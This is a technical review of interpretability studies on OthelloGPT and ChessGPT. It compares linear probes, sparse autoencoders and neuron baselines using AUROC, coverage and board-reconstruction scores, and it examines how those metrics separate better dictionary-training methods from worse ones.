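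Mover-relative labels also suit the task because the rules for a legal move depend only on which discs are the mover's and which are the opponent's, as Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) point out in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*. With these labels, a linear probe worked even on a one-layer version of the model. Nanda and colleagues found parts of the network that attend only to the mover's earlier moves, or only to the opponent's.

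They also tested whether the network uses what the probe reads. To change a disc from "theirs" to "mine", they added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the activations at every layer, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 cases, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, which shows that the network's moves depend on these directions.

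### Floor, ceiling and headroom

The October 2026 reanalysis *How High Is 0.6?* repeated the comparison with fewer training positions. It found that a linear probe for black and white does worse than a record of who placed each disc, while a probe for mine and theirs does much better. The paper measures the difference by comparing each probe's accuracy with a floor and a ceiling.

The floor is the accuracy a probe can reach from a restricted description of the input. The paper's fullest such description for Othello records whether each square has a disc, which player placed it and how long ago, as if no disc were ever flipped. The best of several kinds of probe on this description reaches about 0.80 when squares are labelled black or white and 0.81 when they are labelled mine or theirs.

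The ceiling is the accuracy that the full input makes possible. It is exactly 1 in Othello, because the list of moves determines the board. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, or about 0.2, and can only come from working out which discs have turned over. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

U = (probe accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

| Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of headroom (U) |
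|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black and white | 0.745 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| With a hidden layer, black and white | 0.892 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Linear, mine and theirs | 0.986 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The first probe's accuracy of 0.745 is high mainly because of empty squares, which make up about 46 per cent of squares in the test positions. A linear probe can identify nearly all of them. If it gets them all right, its accuracy on the discs is (0.745 − 0.46)/0.54, or about 53 per cent, barely better than guessing at random. The record of placements is correct for about 64 per cent of the discs.

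The share of the headroom recovered depends on what the floor includes. If the description gives only the square and the move number, the floor drops to 0.62 and the same linear probe recovers 33 per cent. If only linear probes are allowed for the floor, the share is −0.07 instead of −0.30. A description that guessed some of the flips would raise the floor. The result for "mine" and "theirs" changes much less, staying between 0.92 and 0.96 in all these comparisons.

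The list of moves alone determines which squares are still empty, so a feature that matches the label "empty" is no evidence that the network has worked out any flips.

### The test with 180 labels

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Only 9/180 Board State Features in OthelloGPT*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) used the mover-relative labels to test a dictionary. They trained their own OthelloGPT on 640,000 games. Each of the 64 squares can be empty, mine or theirs, which gives 192 labels.

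They measured every match by its AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the study of Go comments. It is the chance that a feature is stronger in a random position where the label is true than in one where it is false, with ties counting as half. A match required a score above 0.9. If a feature never fires when the label is false and fires in a share r of the positions where it is true, its AUROC is r + (1 − r)/2, or (1 + r)/2. Such a feature must therefore fire in more than 80 per cent of the true positions to count as a match. If it fires in only half of them, it scores 0.75 and does not count.

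Linear probes on layer 6 passed the threshold for every label except the 12 for the four central squares. This left 180 labels known to be readable from that layer. Huben and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer, with 1,024 features, about 120 of them active at a time.

Nine features passed, all for the label "empty". The best feature for a disc's owner reached 0.86, on a corner square, where discs can never be flipped. On other squares, the best owner feature reached 0.83. So no feature in the dictionary matched any label that depends on flips, although the probes could decode those labels from the same activations.

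The researchers repeated the training from ten random starts. The matches were mostly for the 12 squares around the centre, where play begins, and for the corners. Only the corners ever had matches for "mine" or "theirs". Several features detected empty squares and only seemed to detect legal moves, because empty squares are often legal moves.

### Weights, layers and model quality

Readers of the report suggested that the autoencoder found so few board features because it had tied weights, meaning that the encoder used the same directions as the decoder. A feature can then fire because the activations point partly in its direction, even when another feature is responsible. An encoder with its own weights can learn to correct for this. Huben tried one and found a small improvement, mostly in layers 2 to 4.

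Changing the layer helped more, with an autoencoder on layer 3 producing up to 30 matches. The researchers revised their headline figure from 9 to 33 out of 180. Only one of the 30 matches was in the ring of 20 squares between the edge and the 12 squares around the centre.

An earlier layer does better even though probes read the board more accurately in later layers. Later layers also have to produce the legal moves, and may combine information about several squares to do so, which can make a label harder to find as a single feature. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board.

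Model quality was another concern. Huben's model predicted an illegal move 5 per cent of the time, about 500 times as often as the original, and the probes on it were wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Another group replied to the report that autoencoders on layer 6 of the original model had given very similar results, but it did not publish full figures. In an earlier project on the original model, *Studying the benefits and limitations of sparse auto-encoders for compositional reasoning tasks*, Girit and Rezaei (2023) could not interpret most of the features they inspected at layer 4. Some features fired mainly when the next move was in one small area of the board. Girit and Rezaei suggested that good strategy made those moves predictable, but the games were random, so such features more likely track where the legal moves are.

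Larger dictionaries on the original model do better, however. The best in *From States to Dynamics* have a coverage near 0.5 out of a possible 0.667. This corresponds to an average F1 of about 0.75 for disc ownership, compared with about 0.4 for a feature that is always on. The count of nine is therefore partly due to a small dictionary and a weak model.

Results also depend on how the autoencoder enforces sparsity. Quaisley (2024), in *Alternative Sparsity Methods*, compared several methods using Huben's model and test at layer 3, with untied weights.

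| How the autoencoder enforces sparsity | Matches out of 180 |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 |
| Penalty on the features' total strength (standard) | 29 |
| Keeps only the 85 strongest features | 34 |
| Penalty on the approximate number of active features | 38 |
| Keeps the 70 strongest and shrinks the rest | 45 |

Almost no features match when nothing in training encourages sparsity, so the standard penalty clearly helps. Quaisley chose the settings partly by guesswork and reports the best autoencoder for each method, so small differences between the methods may not mean much. Even the best autoencoder misses three quarters of the labels.

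### Why sparsity favours combinations

Some critics thought the test checked for the wrong features. They argued that a sparsity penalty favours features for combinations of squares, even if the network represents each square separately.

Suppose the network adds a vector d₁ to its activations when the disc on D3 is mine and d₂ when the disc on D4 is mine, where both vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. When both discs are mine, two single-square features can rebuild d₁ + d₂ with a strength of 1 each, for a total of 2. One feature with the direction (d₁ + d₂)/√2 can rebuild the same vector with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the combined feature has a lower penalty. For a run of n discs, the total strength is n with single-square features and √n with one combined feature, so for five discs the totals are 5 and about 2.24.

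A dictionary can't hold a feature for every combination of squares, because n squares have 3ⁿ possible states. Combinations are useful mainly when they are common, and runs of one colour are common in Othello because trapped discs turn over in lines. Huben and colleagues found a feature that fired when the discs from F2 to F6 were all white, and more weakly when the discs from E2 to E6 were all white.

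Such features score poorly when tested against single squares. Suppose one feature represents "D3 and D4 are both mine" and another represents "D3 is mine but D4 is not". If the two cases are equally common, each feature catches half of the positions where D3 is mine and has an AUROC of 0.75. Neither counts as a match, though together they identify D3 perfectly. A probe limited to a few features at a time would detect this, and Huben agreed that someone should try it. Another approach is to fit rules that combine several squares, which researchers have done for OthelloGPT's neurons, according to *From States to Dynamics*.

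Quaisley goes further and suggests that the network itself may not represent the board one square at a time. The edits by Nanda and colleagues are evidence against this, since changing a single square in the network's activations had the expected effect on the legal moves it predicted. But they don't rule it out, because pushing the activations along one square's direction could also change several features for lines that include the square.

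Huben replied that the result matters even if the critics are right. The network has a representation of the board that people understand and that its moves depend on. The autoencoder missed most of that representation, though it found other features that people could interpret. A dictionary with interpretable features may therefore still lack the particular concept a researcher is looking for.

### A study that preferred autoencoders to probes

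Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) were more favourable to sparse autoencoders in *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer*. They trained an OthelloGPT on random games and judged that autoencoders reveal more distinct and better separated features than linear probes do.

For each of ten random starts, they took the top 50 features with an AUROC above 0.7 for the state of some square, then mapped how often each square appeared among them. Corners and edges stood out in layer 1, and central squares became more prominent in layers 2 and 4. For comparison, they mapped how many of the network's neurons pointed in roughly the same direction as the probe for "mine", and those maps were more scattered.

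Both studies can be right because they count different things. Huben and colleagues started from 180 labels and counted how many had a matching feature, while Du and colleagues started from the best features and looked at which squares they described. If all 50 features described the same ten squares, the map would be very clear, but the features could match at most 30 of the 180 labels. The lower threshold also admits weaker features. A feature with no false positives needs to catch only 40 per cent of the true cases to reach 0.7, compared with 80 per cent for 0.9.

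The maps show which squares have the clearest features in each layer, which can't be seen from a probe's overall accuracy. They don't show that autoencoders recover the board better than probes, because the maps for the probes show individual neurons, while a probe can combine all the activations in a layer. In the same study, the accuracy of the probes rose from layer to layer, and there is no common score on which the autoencoders beat them.

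Du and colleagues also looked for a more strategic concept, stability. A disc is stable if neither player can flip it for the rest of the game. Most of the features with an AUROC above 0.8 for stability were in layers 2 to 4, which fits Huben's finding that matches for single squares were most common in layers 2 and 3.

The code for stability makes this result hard to interpret. It labels a disc stable if the disc is in a corner, on an edge next to a stable disc, or surrounded by eight stable discs. As the paper describes it, the rule ignores colour. If White has a corner and Black has the next square along the edge, the code labels the black disc stable, even though White may be able to flip it by playing on its other side.

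A feature could also score well by detecting only that a corner is occupied, since every disc in a corner is stable. One feature in layer 2 had an AUROC of 0.95 for a corner and 0.91, 0.89 and 0.87 for the next three squares along the edge. A corner detector would produce a similar decline, because the code can label those squares as stable only after someone has taken a corner. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their stability features may be made up of simpler ones for corners and edges. Scoring the features only on positions where that corner is already occupied would help to show whether they detect stability or just the occupied corner.

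## A chess language model scored on pins, forks and piece positions

Huben and colleagues tested whether any single feature could identify the state of an Othello square. Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries on OthelloGPT and on a chess model, and scored them both by how well the best single feature identifies each concept and by how much of the board the most precise features recover together. Their chess concepts also include pins, forks and others that matter for good play. They used no such concepts for Othello, because OthelloGPT learned from random legal moves.

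### ChessGPT

*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) introduced the chess model, ChessGPT. It reads a game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and was trained only to predict the next character. Its vocabulary has 32 characters, and it can read up to 1,023 characters at a time, or about 92 moves by each side. Its 16 million training games came from Lichess.

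The chess model has two versions, and the dictionary study uses the smaller one, which has 8 layers, 512 activations per layer and 25 million parameters. It makes a legal move 99.6 per cent of the time. The 99.8 per cent quoted in the dictionary study is Karvonen's figure for the 16-layer version. Against the weakest level of Stockfish 16, rated about 1,300, the 8-layer model scored 46 per cent, counting a draw as half a win. Memorised games can't explain this, because Karvonen checked a random sample of 100 games and found that by the tenth turn none of them matched a game in the training data.

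Linear probes classify 99.1 per cent of squares correctly from the activations after layer 6, compared with 75 per cent for an untrained copy of the network. Empty squares inflate the untrained copy's score. For the opponent's bishops, the probes have an F1 of 0.985 on the trained network and 0.480 on the untrained one.

### The library and the dictionaries

Besides the 768 concepts for piece positions, the library has 140 that the study calls strategic. They are the 128 for threatened and reachable squares and 12 that each describe the whole board:

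- whether the player to move is in check, could give check, or could capture the opponent's queen
- whether that player still has a queen, or both bishops
- whether that player may still castle at all, on the king's side, or on the queen's side
- whether there is a fork of major pieces, a pin to a king or a legal capture en passant
- whether any move needs extra notation because two pieces of the same type can reach the same square

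A game transcript has no clear board position halfway through a move, for example after the "f" in "Nf3". The researchers therefore used only the activations at the full stop after each move number. The player to move at that point is always White, so "my knight" and "the white knight" mean the same thing.

This choice can hide what a feature responds to. One feature fired for a knight on e2 when Black was to move and for a knight on e7 when White was to move. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the feature detects an enemy knight on the e-file, one square in front of the enemy's back rank. At the full stops, it looks like a detector for a black knight on e7.

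The researchers trained more than 500 dictionaries for each game on the activations after layer 6, using 300 million characters or moves for each dictionary. They used four training methods and varied how strongly training encouraged sparsity. Scoring a dictionary takes less than five minutes, so comparing hundreds is practical. Many of the features tracked only the text, such as the presence of a certain character.

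### Coverage

As before, a feature fires when its strength exceeds a chosen share t of its maximum, f_max, which the researchers estimated from 256,000 characters or moves:

φ(x) = 1 if f(x) > t × f_max, and 0 otherwise

For a library G with |G| concepts, the paper defines coverage as

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g max_t max_i F1(φ_{i,t}; g)

For each concept g, this metric takes the highest F1 of any feature i at any threshold t, then averages these values over the concepts. A dictionary with a perfect feature for every concept would score 1.

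The paper's description of the procedure differs slightly from this formula. It describes trying ten thresholds and keeping the best coverage score, which would mean one threshold for the whole library:

coverage = max_t (1/|G|) Σ_g max_i F1(φ_{i,t}; g)

*From States to Dynamics* prints this second version when it uses the scores on Othello. An invented library of two concepts shows the difference:

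| Threshold | Best F1 for concept A | Best F1 for concept B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.65 |

With a separate threshold for each concept, coverage is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75. With one threshold for both concepts, it is 0.65. Separate thresholds never give a lower score than a shared one, and the two scores are equal when the library has only one concept, so the discrepancy does not affect the scores for pins or forks. Its effect on the scores for piece positions is probably small, because the best threshold was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2.

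Both formulas score a feature on the same positions used to choose it. A dictionary with 8,192 features and ten thresholds gives 81,920 candidates for each concept, so the best match for a rare concept may score well partly by chance. Running the same search on an untrained network gives some idea of how much chance contributes to the score.

### Board reconstruction

Coverage is low when a dictionary has features for combinations of pieces instead of single pieces. A feature for a combination would be precise about each piece in it, but would miss those pieces whenever they appeared without the rest of the combination. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a blog post by the study's first author, gives a reason to expect such features. Chess experts remember realistic positions very well but not random arrangements of pieces, which suggests that they remember patterns,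 and a network might do the same.

The second score therefore asks only for precision. Using one set of games, the researchers listed the concepts that each feature predicts with a precision of at least 0.95. They then rebuilt the positions in a new set of games with the rule

P_g(x) = 1 if any feature on the list for g fires on x, and 0 otherwise

For each position, they compared the predicted pieces with the real ones and computed the F1 score. Board reconstruction is the average of these scores. The printed formula again takes the best threshold inside the average, which would allow a different threshold for each position. The blog post instead describes computing the score at each threshold and reporting the highest.

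Suppose White has a knight on f3 in 1,000 positions. Four features fire only when the knight is there, each in a different 250 of those positions. One fires when White also has a pawn on e4, and the others fire when different pieces accompany the knight. Each feature has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4, so this concept contributes 0.4 to coverage. Together the four features fire in all 1,000 positions, so the concept's F1 in reconstruction is 1.

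The blog post gives feature 172 as an example of a real feature. When it fires at any strength, there is a 98 per cent chance of a white knight on f3 and a 79 per cent chance of a black bishop on g4. When it fires above half its maximum strength, the chance of the bishop also reaches 98 per cent. The feature therefore meets the rule for the knight at every threshold, but for the bishop only at higher ones.

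A reader of the post asked whether feature 172 might track an opening. It might also track a pin, because the bishop pins the knight to the queen when White's queen is on d1 and e2 is empty. The library does not count such pins. The feature earns credit in reconstruction for two piece positions, whichever description is right.

### Scores for piece positions

Karvonen and colleagues report the best score that any dictionary reached:

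| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Dictionary, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Features that are always on cannot explain the chess result. A board holds at most 32 pieces, so on average each of the 768 concepts is true in at most 4.2 per cent (32/768) of positions. An always-on feature would therefore have an average F1 of at most 0.08, far below the trained network's 0.48.

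The floor is much higher in Othello, where a feature that is always on has an F1 of about 0.4 for disc ownership. The maximum coverage is probably 0.667, as in *From States to Dynamics*, because the average seems to include the labels for empty squares but count them as zero. If so, the best dictionary has an average F1 of 0.52/0.667, or 0.78, and the untrained one has 0.40.

An Othello reconstruction score of 0.95 is compatible with the result from Huben and colleagues, who found matches for at most 33 of 180 labels. The better model and larger dictionaries explain part of the difference, but the scoring rule also matters, because reconstruction can combine many features to identify a square.

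The study's appendix gives lower chess scores for the best dictionaries, 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction. Both tables cover piece positions at layer 6, and the difference isn't explained in either caption. The scores for the untrained network are the same in both. The dictionaries do far better on the trained network with either set of figures, but the gap between reconstruction and the probe is 0.31 with the appendix figures, compared with 0.13 with the others. The scores for individual concepts below also come from the appendix, so they may be lower than the best the study's dictionaries achieved.

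The untrained baseline may have had fewer chances to reach a high score. The download page for the dictionaries, *chess saes*, lists the untrained set under a file name ending in "standard", which suggests it includes only one of the four training methods. Having fewer chances is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as that between 0.85 and 0.01.

Scores based on labelled concepts tend to separate trained from untrained language models too. In *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for dictionaries, the trained model did significantly better than the untrained one on most of these scores, but only slightly better on automated interpretability. One label-based score favoured the untrained model, but that comparison may be misleading because probes on the untrained model were much less accurate to begin with.

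### Pieces on their starting squares

The chess scores for piece positions all exclude pieces on their starting squares. A dictionary on the first layer scores 0.01 in reconstruction under this rule and 0.52 without it.

The first layer contains the position of each character in the text, so its features can respond to how early in the game a move comes. Suppose each side has moved five different pieces, with no captures. Guessing that every piece is on its starting square is then correct for 22 of the 32 pieces, which gives an F1 of 2 × 22/(32 + 32), or 0.69. Later in the game, with 14 pieces left and six of them on their starting squares, the same guess scores 2 × 6/(32 + 14), or 0.26. A dictionary can do better than this fixed guess because some of its features fire only early in the text.

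Leaving out empty squares and pieces on their starting squares lowers the probe's F1 only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.98. The rule removes 32 of the 768 combinations of piece and square, so a feature that correctly tracks an unmoved king gets no credit.

The researchers applied no such rule to the strategic concepts, and several of those also depend on how long the game has lasted.

### Check, queens, forks and pins

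| Concept | Probe | Best feature | Best feature, untrained network | Frequency at which an always-on feature would match the untrained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 7% |
| Player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 87% |
| Fork of major pieces | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 4% |
| Pin to a king | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 14% |
| Player to move could give check | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 35% |

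The first three columns are F1 scores. Karvonen and colleagues don't report how often the concepts occur, so the percentages in the last column are only illustrative. They come from solving F1 = 2p/(1 + p) for p.

**Check.** The score for check is perfect, but the transcripts mark every check with a plus sign. If Black captures on c3 with check, the text reads "Bxc3+ 8." and the full stop comes three characters after the plus sign. A network can therefore detect check by carrying the plus sign forward to the full stop, without working out where any piece stands. The untrained network receives the same text and scores only 0.13, so training matters, but it may have taught the network about notation rather than chess. Kutasov and Steinberg examined these features further in *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*.

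**Queen.** The best feature for "has a queen" has an F1 of 0.96, but the best feature from an untrained network scores 0.93. White still has a queen in most positions, so a feature that was always on would score well, and one that turned off late in the game would score better. Karvonen and colleagues also attribute high untrained scores to correlations with the move number and with patterns in the text. The probe reads the concept perfectly from the trained network, so there is no sign in the table that the network fails to track queens. F1 on this concept is a poor test of whether a individual feature tracks them.

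The best feature for forks scores 0.38, well below the probe but well above the untrained score of 0.07. If 4 per cent of all positions contained a fork, forks would be almost ten times as common in the positions where a feature with a precision and recall of 0.38 fires. Some of this could come from a simpler concept. For instance, a feature that detects attacks on the queen would also fire on many forks.

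The trained network scores only slightly lower on pins than on forks, but the untrained network already scores 0.25 on pins, so training improves the score by 0.08, compared with 0.31 for forks. Averaging the two trained scores would obscure this difference.

For the "possible check" concept discussed earlier, the best feature scores only 0.02 higher than in the untrained network, and features that are nearly always active may explain both scores. "Extra notation" follows the same pattern, with 0.57 for the trained network and 0.52 for the untrained one.

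The clearest success, which the table does not include, is detecting when an en passant capture is legal. The best feature scores 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the probe and 0.06 for the untrained network. The concept is rare, and the text does not indicate when such a capture is available, so the network has to combine the opponent's last move with the position of the player's own pawn.

The probes themselves have an F1 below 0.95 for six of the 15 rows in the appendix, including forks and pins. Karvonen and colleagues say this suggests that ChessGPT doesn't represent those concepts linearly, and that more experiments are needed to tell whether it represents them at all. The low feature scores for forks and pins may therefore not be due to a flaw in the dictionaries.

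### A precise pin detector and a low pin score

The study shows three features with a precision above 0.95, including one it calls a pin detector. This feature fires when a player has blocked a check along a diagonal, wherever this happens and whichever piece blocks. For example, White's bishop on b5 checks a king on e8, and Black blocks with a bishop on d7. The blocking bishop is pinned because it can't leave the diagonal.

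Nearly all of the feature's firings are therefore pins, but most pins arise in other ways. A player can attack a piece that was already in front of its king, or castle into a pin. The published scores put a limit on how many pins the detector can catch. A feature with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of R has an F1 of

F1 = 1.9R/(0.95 + R)

The highest F1 of any pin feature is 0.33, so recall can be at most 0.20, which means the detector misses at least four pins in five.

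Reconstruction gives a tighter limit, because all the precise pin features in a dictionary together reach an F1 of at most 0.20. If their combined predictions are nearly always right, they catch at most about 0.20/(2 − 0.20), or 11 per cent, of pins. The feature with an F1 of 0.33 therefore probably fires on a larger share of pins but also on many positions without one, unlike the precise detector in the figure.

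High precision doesn't show that the network works out the geometry of a pin, either, because it could find some pins from cues in the notation alone. A player can answer a check by moving the king, capturing the checking piece or blocking. If a plus sign is followed by a move that is neither a king move nor a capture, that move must be a block, and the blocking piece is always pinned. The feature's preference for diagonals suggests that it uses more than these cues, but testing this would require transcripts without the plus signs.

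The two scores diverge in both directions across the library:

| Concept | Best feature | Reconstruction | Reconstruction, untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece positions | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Threatened squares | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Castling rights | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Legal en passant | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Player to move could give check | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Fork of major pieces | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
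| Pin to a king | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Reconstruction is higher when many precise features each cover part of a concept, as with the knight on f3, and lower when few features are precise enough to count. For example, a feature that detects a possible check with a precision of 0.6 can contribute to coverage but not to reconstruction.

That strictness is useful for common concepts. A feature that is always on has a precision equal to the concept's frequency, so it can't pass the 0.95 rule unless the concept is nearly always true. This removes the problem in the row for a possible check, where the reconstruction score is 0.27 for the trained network and 0.03 for the untrained one. The trained network has some features that reliably indicate an available check, which coverage alone would not have shown.

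The rule protects less well against clues from the move number. Castling is nearly always possible in the first few moves, so a feature that fires only then is precise without containing any information about the king or rooks. The untrained network scores 0.75 for castling rights. It scores 0.73 for threatened squares, probably because Black's pieces nearly always guard certain squares on their own side of the board.

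### Individual neurons as a baseline

One can score the network's own units to find out what the dictionary adds. Each layer of ChessGPT contains neurons, and the layer combines their outputs and adds the result to the 512 activations.

After submitting the paper, Karvonen and colleagues computed both scores for the neurons in layer 6. The blog post reports that the neurons did surprisingly well in reconstruction, though not as well as the dictionaries, and that coverage was also quite high for OthelloGPT's neurons. The amount of board information rose and fell across the layers in the same way for probes, dictionaries and neurons.

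In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained similar models on the same kind of transcripts. The 4,096 neurons in layer 6 of an ordinary network had a coverage of 0.356 and a reconstruction of 0.608. These models had a tenth as many training steps as ChessGPT, so the figures are only roughly comparable with those for ChessGPT's dictionaries, but they are much closer to the dictionary scores than to the untrained baseline of 0.11 and 0.01. Much of the alignment with piece positions seems to exist in single neurons before anyone trains a dictionary.

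In another experiment, Yang and colleagues compared two ways of using a similar number of parameters. A dictionary with 4,096 features, trained on a network with 2,048 neurons per layer, reached a coverage of 0.45. A wider network with 8,192 neurons per layer and no dictionary reached 0.53. The researchers conclude that wide layers with few active neurons are easier to interpret. But coverage takes the best match for each concept, and the wider network had twice as many candidates as the dictionary, which may explain part of its advantage.

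The paper's own design, MoE-X, sends each character through only two of eight groups of neurons, favouring the groups with the fewest active neurons. It scored 0.428 for coverage and 0.840 for reconstruction. SoLU, an older type of neuron designed to be more interpretable, scored 0.306 and 0.343, below ordinary neurons on both measures.

### What the researchers say the scores leave out

The library may omit concepts the network uses, and player skill is a known example. A probe on the 8-layer ChessGPT distinguishes players rated below 1,550 from those above 2,050 with 88.6 per cent accuracy, while a probe on an untrained copy reaches 70.2 per cent. Players of very different strength can reach the same position in different games, so no function of the board could supply the skill label, and even a clear feature for skill would add nothing to either score.

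The researchers also don't know what a perfect dictionary would score. Their blog post says that a dictionary might faithfully capture the network's representations and still have a coverage well below 1. If ChessGPT represents "knight on f3 and bishop on g4" as a unit, a dictionary that split it into two features would have higher coverage but be less faithful to the network. The researchers are more confident that ChessGPT tracks the board than that it represents a fork, so a low fork score is harder to interpret than a low score for piece positions.

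The post acknowledges that the 0.95 cut-off is arbitrary. The paper warns that other ways of recovering the board from the features could give qualitatively different results. The researchers also did not measure how easily a person could understand the precise features, and a feature that is precise for three piece positions can still respond to something nobody has described.

The scores apply only to chess and Othello models. The study did not test whether its features help with other tasks, such as explaining why ChessGPT chose a move. Later studies, including *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), have mainly used the scores to compare types of dictionary.

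## Whether the board-game scores separate better dictionaries from worse

Karvonen and colleagues proposed using coverage and board reconstruction to compare methods of training dictionaries. Until then, researchers had relied mostly on two measures that need no labels. These are L0, the average number of active features, and loss recovered, which measures how well the network still predicts the next character or move when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activations. Loss recovered is 1 if the predictions are as good as with the real activations, and 0 if they are as bad as when every activation is set to zero.

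### Larger dictionaries and p-annealing

The main evidence for the coverage and reconstruction scores comes from comparing dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 features. The two sizes looked equally good on L0 and loss recovered, but the larger dictionaries scored higher on both new measures in chess and Othello. Karvonen and colleagues had expected larger dictionaries to be better because of their greater capacity, and conclude that the new scores detect an improvement the older measures miss.

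Part of this result may come from having more candidate features for each concept, since adding features to a dictionary, even random ones, cannot lower its coverage. A fairer test would pool two 4,096-feature dictionaries trained from different random starts and compare them with one 8,192-feature dictionary. Reconstruction is less affected because it counts only precise features.

The scores also favoured p-annealing, a training method that the same paper introduced. It replaces the usual sparsity penalty with

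λ(f₁ᵖ + f₂ᵖ + … + f_mᵖ)

and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training. As p falls, the penalty depends less on how strong the active features are and more on how many there are.

For example, when p is 1, a feature with a strength of 0.25 adds a sixteenth as much to the penalty as one with a strength of 4. When p is 0.2, they add 0.76 and 1.32, so the weak feature adds more than half as much as the strong one. Lowering p therefore pushes training more toward turning off weak features and less toward shrinking strong ones. Karvonen and colleagues start with p at 1 because a low p makes training more likely to get stuck in a poor solution. As they lower p, they adjust λ to keep the strength of the penalty roughly constant.

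Dictionaries with p-annealing had better coverage than standard ones, but they also did better on the older measures, so coverage only confirmed what those measures showed. The comparison with gated dictionaries is more informative. Gated dictionaries compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly, and they need 50 per cent more computation per pass. In chess, they recovered more loss than p-annealed dictionaries but had about the same coverage. The experiment doesn't show whether loss recovered or coverage is the better guide to a dictionary's quality.

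Dictionaries of similar sparsity score best on both the old and new measures. The board-game scores, coverage and reconstruction, were highest for dictionaries that rebuilt the activations well from few features. These dictionaries also had the most coherent features on manual inspection.

*Playing Dumb* uses the same idea to check its own dictionaries rather than to rank methods. It tracks the AUC of the best feature for each of 29 board properties, such as checks and open files, and for each of 64 piece locations.

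### Nested dictionaries

In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues used the chess scores to test a method of their own. A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder contains small dictionaries inside larger ones, like Russian dolls. The first group of features has to rebuild the activations alone, then a larger group that includes the first has to do so, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Training minimises the sum of the errors,

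Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖²

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features.

Matryoshka dictionaries are nested to prevent absorption, in which a general feature stops firing on cases that a more specific feature covers. For instance, a feature for words that begin with E might not fire on "Elephant" if a more specific feature covers that word. On Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 with 40 active features, compared with 0.49 for a similar dictionary without nesting.

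On ChessGPT, Bussmann and colleagues found no significant difference in coverage or reconstruction between Matryoshka dictionaries and standard, p-annealed, gated or TopK ones, the last of which keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. The best scores of each type were similar and mostly came from dictionaries with no more than 150 active features. Above that level, the Matryoshka dictionaries scored somewhat lower than the others.

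Bussmann and colleagues suggest that the decline may be partly due to the width of ChessGPT, which has 512 activations per layer. The 150 active features in a dictionary equal more than a quarter of that number, while their highest setting on Gemma, 320, equals 14 per cent of its 2,304 activations per layer. But the other dictionaries used the same 512 activations and did not decline as much, so width can't be the whole explanation. It also doesn't explain why nesting brought no advantage at low activity.

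Absorption should lower coverage noticeably if it is common. A feature for a knight on f3 that never fires wrongly has an F1 of 0.68 if it misses 49 per cent of cases, and 0.97 if it misses 5 per cent. The similar scores therefore suggest either that absorption is not what limits coverage in chess, or that nesting does not fix it there.

The library may also be a poor test of nesting because none of the 768 piece positions is more general than another. On Gemma, the smallest group makes up one thirty-second of the dictionary. In a chess dictionary with 8,192 features, the same proportion would give a smallest group of 256 features, too few to have one for each piece position.

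### A mixture of experts scored on chess

Yang and colleagues used the scores to rank networks by their own neurons, including MoE-X, whose eight groups of neurons are known as experts. Some of their results, including ones that test how MoE-X was trained, are:

| Network | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary network, trained for longer | 0.377 | 0.674 |
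| PEER (many very small experts) | 0.323 | 0.426 |
| Switch (a standard mixture of experts) | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, trained from scratch | 0.398 | 0.657 |
| MoE-X, started from a trained ordinary network | 0.428 | 0.840 |

These differences clearly separate some designs. Across the nine designs in the main comparison, coverage and reconstruction also give similar rankings, with a rank correlation of about 0.83. But Switch and MoE-X differ in coverage by only 0.004, and Yang and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary between training runs.

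Training history matters about as much as design. Starting from a trained network raised MoE-X's reconstruction score by 0.183. Without that start, MoE-X scored slightly below the ordinary network with extra training. Yang and colleagues point out that each expert trains on only part of the data, which puts a mixture trained from scratch at a disadvantage.

A single change can also raise one score and lower the other. Replacing the neurons' activation function with ReLU reduced the number of active neurons from nearly 4,096 to about 300. Reconstruction rose from 0.734 to 0.829, but coverage fell slightly, from 0.424 to 0.418. The sparser neurons were apparently more precise but did not match any one concept better.

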